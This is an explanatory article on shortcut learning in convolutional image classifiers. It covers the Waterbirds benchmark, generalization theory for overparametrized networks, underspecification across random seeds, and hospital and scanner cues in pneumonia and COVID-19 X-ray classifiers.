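# Shortcut learning in overparametrized convolutional neural networks

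## What a shortcut is and how it is recognised

Shortcut learning is when classifiers tend to rely on a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study, and the networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans. Dartmouth Health, where Schilling works, pointed out that such predictions have no medical basis. The networks must therefore have used something else in the images that correlated with diet.

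### Networks, training and groups

The standard image model in this research is the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Its first layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of perhaps 3 by 3 weights. The layer slides every filter across the image and records how well the pixels at each position match it. Later layers apply filters to the resulting maps and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns, starting with edges, then textures, then perhaps a beak. Pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest or the average response in each neighbourhood, which discards much of the information about where a pattern occurred. A final linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the remaining responses, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

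To train the network, a programmer chooses a loss function, which gives each image a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. The training loss is the average of this number over all training images. Gradient descent lowers it in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes only this average. The average does not depend on which part of the image produced the score, so a correct answer based on the sky lowers the loss as much as one based on the bird.

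A network is *overparametrized* when it has enough parameters to reach zero training error, usually in many different ways. The training images then don't determine which of these solutions the network learns. Some solutions involve memorization, which means fitting a training example through its individual noise, such as a stray twig or a quirk of the lighting, in a way that doesn't help on any other example.

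Suppose a training set contains 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 95% of each kind have a matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The bird is the *core feature*, the property that defines the task. The background becomes a *shortcut feature* if the network learns to use it, and the statistical link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*. The majority groups are the 475 waterbirds on water and the 475 landbirds on land. The minority groups are the 25 waterbirds on land and the 25 landbirds on water.

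A model that uses only the background gets the 950 right and the 50 wrong. It scores 95% on an *in-distribution test*, which uses new photographs drawn in the same way as the training set. On an *out-of-distribution test*, where the correlations differ, it can do far worse, and it scores 0% if every photograph is mismatched. A model that uses only the bird and misclassifies one bird in ten, whatever the background, scores 90% on both tests. Anyone who compares the two models only on the in-distribution test will therefore choose the one that uses only the background.

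Worst-group error is the usual guard against that mistake. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write a group as a pair $g = (y, a)$ of a label and a spurious attribute, which in the example are the bird and the background. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data and $\mathrm{Err}_g$ the error rate inside it, then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Err}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group error} = \max_g \mathrm{Err}_g .$$

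The background reader has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%. For the imperfect bird reader both figures are 10%.

The example is a simplified version of a real benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, with 95% of each class on the matching background and only 56 waterbirds on land. The test set splits each class equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. To estimate average accuracy on the training distribution, the researchers weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. By this measure, a CNN with standard training averaged 97.3%, but it scored only 60.0% on its worst group. A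 network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, which suggests that a network can rely on a shortcut partially.

### Overfitting and shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into nested sets by the tests they pass. Their toy task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

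A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution. Of all possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel, only some fit the training set. Those that fit it but fail on new images from the same distribution are overfitting rules. In the toy task of telling stars from moons, at least three rules pass the in-distribution test as well: judging by position, counting white pixels (moons are smaller than stars), and judging by shape. Only shape, the intended rule, still works when the test images vary in position and size, so position and pixel count are shortcuts.

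When Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on this task, it learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the label. The network was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They write in a footnote that the same shortcut is ruled out "by design" for a CNN, but in a later box they claim only that convolutions make location harder to use. The milder claim is safer, because a CNN can still use location if its final layer has a separate weight for each position in the last map. It loses that ability only if pooling runs over the whole map. Either way, the architecture affects which shortcuts are available to a network, so a demonstration on one kind of network may not apply to another.

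The bird photographs show where the usual check on a model goes wrong:

| What the model does | Training set | In-distribution test | New mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorized all 1,000 photographs, guesses on new ones | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the background | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Reads the background, has memorized the 50 exceptions | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Reads the bird, misreads one in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

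Ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap between 100% accuracy in training and 50% on new photographs. A network that relies on the background shows no gap. An overparametrized network can also do what the third row describes, overfitting 50 photographs and taking a shortcut on the other 950. Its five-point gap looks like the small loss that practitioners expect from any good classifier.

Different tests expose overfitting and shortcut learning, but the two can occur together in one network. Sagawa and colleagues observed something close to this in 2019. Their networks classified nearly every training image correctly, even in the worst group, and the poor test results came from a generalization gap that was small on average but large for the rare groups.

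Researchers also call shortcut learning "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

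### Who decides what the task is about

All of this assumes that somebody knows the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer, but add that people often have clear expectations. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize to unseen data, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53 because a human would not use it. Many papers included more than one of these reasons.

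A correlation can meet one of these criteria and not another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because the moon drives both. The link is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Generalization is also hard to use as a criterion, because no rule generalizes to every possible distribution and researchers rarely specify which ones they mean. In Waterbirds, the background counts as irrelevant because the people who built the dataset decided that it should, but a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake will reasonably treat the lake as evidence of what the shape is.

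Formal definitions still leave room for this choice. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but such an attribute does predict the label in the training set, so the definition makes sense only relative to other data in which the link is gone. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, defines shortcuts as non-causal, task-irrelevant signals that predict within the training distribution and become unstable when it shifts. A signal may meet some of these three criteria and not others. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition. The definition it proposes compares features and includes the model's reliance on them, so no feature is a shortcut by itself. A definite claim that a network has taken a shortcut therefore has to specify the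 intended feature and the shift in the data that would reveal the network's use of a different one.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

An *audit* of a trained classifier works much like Pfungst's test of the horse with blinders. Researchers change or withhold something to find out what the classifier depends on. Some audits test it on images from another source. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) did this across three hospital systems, and *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did it with chest X-rays from a second dataset. Other audits alter the image itself. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of medical images, and *RoentMod* digitally adds a single disease to a healthy chest X-ray and measures whether the predicted probability of other diseases changes.

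An audit can show that a network depends on a particular region, finding or source of images, but it is less able to show why. Accuracy may drop at a new hospital because the network relied on marks of the old one, or because the patients differ or the doctors there label differently. A network that passes an audit may still use a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, the masking test gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays and no sign of them in glaucoma detection, but the paper warns that a network can focus on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature inside it. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that networks may use features humans cannot notice, and that saliency maps, the heat maps meant to mark the pixels behind a decision, can fail basic sanity checks.

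Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests on which most current models struggle. This is sensible for improving models, but because the tests are selected for their difficulty, their results cannot be used to estimate how common shortcuts are.

In a *planted-feature experiment*, the researcher adds a cue to the images, for instance by colouring handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label. The researcher therefore knows the cue and its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label. If the researcher changes only the predictivity and the network's behaviour changes, the correlation caused the change. The method's weakness is that the task is artificial. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the synthetic datasets, including coloured digits, were so simple that the network learned the core feature as well. How strongly a network relies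 on a planted cue therefore depends on how hard the rest of the task is, and results on coloured digits give little indication of how a network would treat a hospital's X-rays.

A *model-size study* varies the number of parameters while keeping the data and the training objective fixed. It can show whether worst-group error rises or falls with size under the chosen conditions, but not why. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) increased the width of a CNN from 1 to 96 on photographs of faces. For Waterbirds, it kept the CNN frozen and widened only a *random features model* on top of it, which is a fixed random layer followed by a trained one. The paper also used a training objective that gives rare groups extra weight, so the trend it found may not hold under standard training.

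Explanations come from *mathematical models*. The 2020 paper replaces images with two blocks of noisy numbers, one centred on the label and the other on the spurious attribute. The groups differ only in label and attribute, and the noise levels alone determine how hard each block is to read. This setting is simple enough to prove that a given mechanism is sufficient to produce a shortcut, but the proof does not show that the same mechanism operates in a real CNN. Sagawa and colleagues name two things their simulation leaves out, both very important for photographs: recognizing the object may take a more complex function of the input than recognizing the background, and training may favour simpler functions.

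An *intervention* alters the data, the architecture or the training and checks whether reliance on the shortcut declines. It is the most useful kind of evidence in practice, and it can also test a theory. The analysis in the 2020 paper implied, counterintuitively, that discarding majority examples should help the worst group more than giving minority examples extra weight, and the experiments agreed. This supports the theory, but less than it may seem, because discarding data also shrinks the training set and alters the balance of the classes, and a remedy can work for reasons other than the one that suggested it. This remedy also requires someone to know the groups beforehand, so a hospital that has not noticed the cue cannot balance its data against it. And if researchers measure success only on the cue they set out to remove, they may not notice that the network has come to rely on another.

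## What learning theory says about networks that can memorise their training data

Statistical learning theory studies when a low error on training examples implies a low error on new ones. For a classifier $h$, let $\hat R(h)$ be its error rate on $n$ training examples and $R(h)$ its probability of misclassifying a new example from the same distribution. The difference between them is the generalization gap. If someone chooses $h$ before seeing the data, the two are almost certainly close when $n$ is large, for the same reason that opinion polls work. This argument doesn't apply to a trained classifier, because the training algorithm chooses $h$ after seeing the data. The more classifiers it can choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the training set by luck.

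Classical bounds therefore add a penalty that grows with the *capacity* of the set of available classifiers, meaning its size or flexibility. In the simplest version, for a finite set $\mathcal H$, the following holds for every member at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A small version of a CNN called Inception has 1,649,402 parameters, or 33 per photograph. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has about $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ possible settings, so $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is about 36.6 million and the penalty is about $\sqrt{36.6\text{ million}/100{,}000} \approx 19$. The test error is then at most the training error plus 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*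 because it holds for any classifier, since no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing the penalty to 10 percentage points would take about 1.8 billion photographs.

Counting settings is a crude way to measure capacity, and theorists have finer measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the set can fit random labels. Neither necessarily increases with the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite the curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. It also seemed possible that a network with many parameters could have low capacity, because gradient descent might only ever reach a small, simple subset of the functions that the network can represent. The classical account would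 then still explain why the network does well on new images.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that possibility. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by one drawn at random from the ten classes. They kept the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings the same. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorization. The table gives the accuracies without explicit regularization (measures that discourage too close a fit, such as a penalty on large weights).

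| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (CNN) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (CNN) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes without any tuning for the task. CNNs reached zero training error even when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels, so the convolutional structure doesn't prevent memorization.

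A set of networks that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum, which makes that bound vacuous as well. The same reasoning applies to the VC dimension. So gradient descent is not confined to a small, simple subset of functions. Randomizing the labels increased the small Inception network's generalization gap from 14 points to 90, even though its size, architecture and training algorithm stayed the same. Those three things alone therefore can't explain the difference, and any explanation must also take the data into account. *Uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, can't explain the difference because its definition ignores the labels.

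Adding explicit regularization to the classical account doesn't explain why these networks generalize either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set when trained with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and still scored 85.75% when trained with neither.

### Benign overfitting and double descent

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a share of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90%, the error rate of guessing, only as all the labels became random. The networks had learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the labels that didn't fit it. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*, meaning a perfect fit to noisy training data that does little harm on new data.

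Bartlett and colleagues, whose analysis Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, studied memorisation in linear regression with very many features. They split the fitted function into a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which makes the function pass through each noisy training point while hardly affecting predictions elsewhere.

The overfitting is benign only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The bird classifier described earlier classifies by background and has memorized the 50 mismatched photographs. The background rule is its simple part, and the memorized photographs are its spikes. Its error is only 5% on new photographs from the same source. The theory does not distinguish the 50 mismatched photographs from noise, although they are the most informative examples in the training set.

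In the textbook picture, test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model is flexible enough to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin et al., 2018) extended this curve to larger models. In the extended curve, called *double descent*, test error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again, sometimes below its first minimum.

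Linear regression shows why test error peaks when there are exactly as many parameters as examples. Normally only one setting of the parameters then fits all the training data, including the noise, and it often does so with huge weights whose effects cancel out only on the training points. With more parameters, many settings fit perfectly, and the algorithm can find one with smaller weights. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that the peak also appears when the number of parameters stays fixed and the number of examples grows towards it.

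How often double descent matters in practice is less clear. The networks in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) were trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) cites an earlier finding that the effect is most prominent with such added noise and weaker when training stops early. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in studies that scale up language models or vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs. The effect is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting, but practitioners shouldn't expect to see it in an ordinary training run.

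### Implicit bias

Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and both phenomena depend on which one the training algorithm finds. The algorithm's tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others is called its *implicit bias*, because it isn't written explicitly into the loss.

In linear regression the preference is known exactly. If training starts from $w = 0$, gradient descent finds the zero-error solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm* solution. The model predicts $w \cdot x$, and each training example changes the weights $w$ by a multiple of its own input vector $x$, so the weights are always a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one zero-error solution has that form. Any other is that solution plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, which leaves every prediction on the training set unchanged but increases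 the sum of squared weights.

Suppose a model is trained on a single example with two features, $x = (1, 3)$, and a target of 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ fit it using only the first feature, and $(0, \tfrac13)$ fit it using only the second. Gradient descent arrives at $(0.1, 0.3)$, so nine tenths of the prediction comes from the second feature, only because its values are larger. If a new example has the second feature reversed, $x = (1, -3)$, the model predicts $-0.8$. All three sets of weights have the same training loss, so the preference for the second feature comes from the algorithm. In classification, the corresponding preference is for large margins, which theorists have used to explain some shortcuts.

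For deep networks the preference is harder to identify. Sterkenburg and colleagues report Belkin's suggestion that training picks the smoothest function among those that fit the data perfectly, for some suitable notion of smoothness. Many researchers credited this preference to *stochastic* gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of images. Later experiments weakened that idea. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) recounts that Geiping and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set at every step and still reached 95.67% test accuracy after adding explicit regularization. Chiang and colleagues sampled weights at random until some gave a low loss, and these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. The title of *Deep lifts* (2026) similarly claims that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer".

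If that is right, much of the preference comes from the network itself, because most weight settings that fit the data compute fairly simple functions. Changing the optimizer would then do little to change which features a network uses.

### Is there a mystery at all?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, thinks the puzzle comes largely from using the wrong bounds. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparametrized models all occur outside deep learning, and that decades-old theory covers them. His main idea is the *soft inductive bias*, where a learner allows all solutions but prefers simple ones, rather than forbidding complicated ones.

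Wilson's running example is a polynomial of very high order, with a penalty on the coefficient of $x^j$ that grows with $j$. Such a polynomial fits points on a straight line with a straight line, because the higher terms are penalised more and don't improve the fit. Given pure noise, it uses the higher terms to fit that too. A 150th-order polynomial of this kind therefore behaves much like Zhang's networks. Wilson found the same behaviour in a Gaussian process, a statistical model with no layers, which he fitted to CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of altered labels.

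The formal part of his case replaces the size of $\mathcal H$ with a weight $P(h)$ that someone assigns to each classifier before seeing the data. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}} .$$

If all settings of the small Inception network get equal weight, the penalty is again 19, which makes the bound useless. Wilson instead gives more weight to classifiers with a short description. If a trained network compresses to $C$ bits, then $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. A researcher can train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress the file, and put the error and the compressed size into the bound. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who used this method to bound the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

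With 50,000 images, a penalty of 16.6 points allows a description of about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte, whereas the raw weights of the small Inception network take up 53 million bits. The formula also passes the random-label test. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must carry about 166,000 bits of information about them, which raises the penalty to about 107 points. The bound therefore becomes vacuous exactly where generalization is impossible, which no bound based on capacity alone achieves.

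*Spectral methods* (2026), a paper on quantum computing and machine learning, uses Wilson's phrase "soft simplicity bias" to sum up the lessons of deep learning. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more critical in their philosophical reply. They argue that in the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a *set* of classifiers to good generalization, whatever the world is like. The newer accounts refer to the simplicity of an *individual* classifier, which depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one language can have a long description in another. They know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity, by itself, to generalization.

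Wilson's bound looks like such a theorem, and Sterkenburg and colleagues address similar bounds in a footnote. The bound holds for any choice of $P$, including one that favours complicated functions. It is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen $P$, and that depends on the data. In discussing appeals to an ideal learner that prefers short programs, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly argues that finding a simplicity bias in neural networks is only a starting point for explaining their success.

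The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wilson is right that a bound can certify a particular network after training, which answers the 2016 challenge to find any measure by which these networks count as simple. But as his critics point out, the bound doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs are compressible. Wilson attributes this to a bias towards simplicity in both networks and natural data, but he concedes that it is still an open question why larger networks seem to compress better. If *Position* (2025) is correct that many of the proposed measures are fragile, the search for a reliable one isn't over either.

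Among other ways the gap might close, Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a preference for simplicity works because people produce simple patterns when they collect, sort and label data. They don't endorse this explanation. The habit of photographing waterbirds on water also produces a simple pattern, so a preference for simplicity will favour that shortcut too.

### What an in-distribution guarantee leaves open

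The dispute is about why overparametrized networks do well on new examples from the training distribution. Resolving it wouldn't explain which of many equally accurate rules a network adopts, which is the question shortcut learning raises. Every bound above limits $R(h)$, the error on data drawn like the training data, and a shortcut keeps that error low by definition. Even a theory that predicted $R(h)$ exactly would give 5% for the background rule and 10% for the imperfect bird rule, so anyone who used it to choose between them would still choose the shortcut.

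How much an in-distribution guarantee implies about a rare group is easy to work out. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the distribution and the average error is at most $\varepsilon$, then even if all the errors fall on that group,

$$\mathrm{Err}_g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_g} .$$

In the Waterbirds benchmark, 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%) show waterbirds on land, so a model with an average error of 1.2% could misclassify all of them. To guarantee an error below 10% on this group, the average error would have to be below 0.12%. The best bound that Wilson quotes for CIFAR-10 is more than a hundred times larger, even though average error on CIFAR-10 is easier to bound than error on a rare group. If a group is missing from the training distribution, no in-distribution guarantee applies to it.

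### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts can arise in two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, as in the bird example, the shortcut scores higher than the bird rule on the in-distribution test. In the second, the two rules score equally well, so something other than test accuracy must determine which one the network learns.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same in-distribution performance. Overparametrization makes this almost inevitable, since the network has more parameters than there are data points to determine them.

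To test whether such models differ, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard CNN, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The researchers also took BiT, a much larger CNN already trained on a bigger dataset, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the new weights. They then ran stress tests on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

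| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in-distribution | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. In-distribution scores did little to predict which copies would score best on corrupted images, since the correlations were weak and statistically compatible with zero. Pairs of copies disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs in the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on about 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

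D'Amour and colleagues conclude that an underspecified procedure chooses arbitrarily among equally good models, but their figures suggest something more limited. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of their 50 copies of ResNet-50 by an average of 56 points, while changing the seed typically changed it by two or three. Most of the failure was common to all the copies, so it can't be due to the seed. The researchers treat a uniform drop as a sign that the training data conflict with the intended use, but an implicit bias shared by every copy would produce the same drop, even where the data allowed a better rule. They note that retraining with new seeds explores only a small part of the possible models, so the spread understates how different those models could be.

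The paper also gives a mathematical version of the experiment, using a random features model that fits its training data perfectly. Two models with independently drawn random first layers have indistinguishable in-distribution errors. Yet for either model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely changes the other's. The shift is chosen adversarially, so the result proves that such weaknesses exist but not that ordinary changes in the data will expose them.

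Two experiments on medical images tested more natural changes in the data. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease, identical except for the starting weights of their final training stage, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The smaller number of unfamiliar images (287 against 3,712) didn't easily explain this ($p = 0.007$). Ten skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. Their variation looked systematic for only one of the four skin types examined ($p = 0.03$), and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

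None of these image tests isolates a particular shortcut. The paper's most direct measurement of one comes from language models. The researchers trained 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are, and checked how strongly each associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending only on the random seed. All the versions performed about equally well on the standard test, and their scores gave little indication of which relied most on gender.

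## Shortcuts found in medical image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can behave differently on unfamiliar images, but they didn't identify the cues behind the differences. Researchers in medical imaging have often identified such cues. Most measure performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

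### Hospitals with different rates of disease

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a CNN with about 7 million parameters, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept another 3,807 from Indiana for external testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUC of three networks on images that weren't used to train them.

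| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored no higher than 0.815 within either of its own hospitals, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't show a loss of skill at an unfamiliar hospital. The network reached 0.931 only when ranking patients from the two hospitals against each other, and many of those pairs can be ranked correctly just by knowing which hospital each image came from.

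Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data and 20% of the other images. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If ties count as half, its AUC is

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.91 - 0.20) \approx 0.86 .$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the test images, and it scored 0.861.

They also trained a separate CNN to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the CNN detected subtle differences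 in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

Although one network can identify the hospital, another may not use it to predict pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, keeping pneumonia at 5% of patients overall and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Since only the link between hospital and disease had changed, that link must have produced the higher pooled score. Whether the network also became worse at recognizing pneumonia is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed the disease and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641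 overlap.

A drop in scores on external data doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut. The networks trained at a single hospital couldn't have used the hospital as a cue, because it was the same for every training image, yet each lost between 5 and 9 points at the other large hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and many were too ill to be moved to the radiology department. The software that labelled its images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

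Training at a single hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. On 6,254 test images, a CNN could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward, where 41.1% of patients had pneumonia, or from the emergency department, where 32.8% did. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

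Memorization doesn't explain these results. Although the network had about 60 parameters for every training image, training ended when its performance on held-out images from the same hospitals stopped improving, and it generalized well by the usual standard.

### When sick and healthy patients come from different sources

Few hospitals see enough cases of a disease to train a network, so they pool their images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers therefore combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. In the combined data, the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly, whereas in the pneumonia study it was only correlated with the diagnosis.

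In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined several networks trained on such data. The networks appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the three traced the cause by making saliency maps, using generative models to transform images, and editing other images by hand. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the computer science department where Lee's group works, reported that the networks ignored clinically significant signs and relied on cues such as text markers.

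Other researchers had cropped the images to the lungs, which removes the text, but their nearly perfect network still failed on real clinical data. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) suspected that the remaining cues were contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings. These cues are harder to remove because signs of disease are also differences in contrast.

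To test a dataset for these cues, they trained networks called "shortcut detectives". They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast or the sharpness of one half. Since all the patients were healthy, a network could tell the halves apart only by the alteration. They then ran each network on X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. The further the AUC is from 0.5, in either direction, the better contrast or sharpness separates the two groups.

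The researchers first tested the detectives on data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. The detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on these images, but separated the groups perfectly after the researchers introduced a difference in contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, they scored 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 on three datasets curated by medical professionals.

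The researchers then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, and tested both on the three medical datasets.

| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | US, several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier trained on COVIDx had the highest internal score but did barely better than chance on other data. The modest score of 0.78 is probably closer to what a network can learn about COVID-19 from a chest X-ray.

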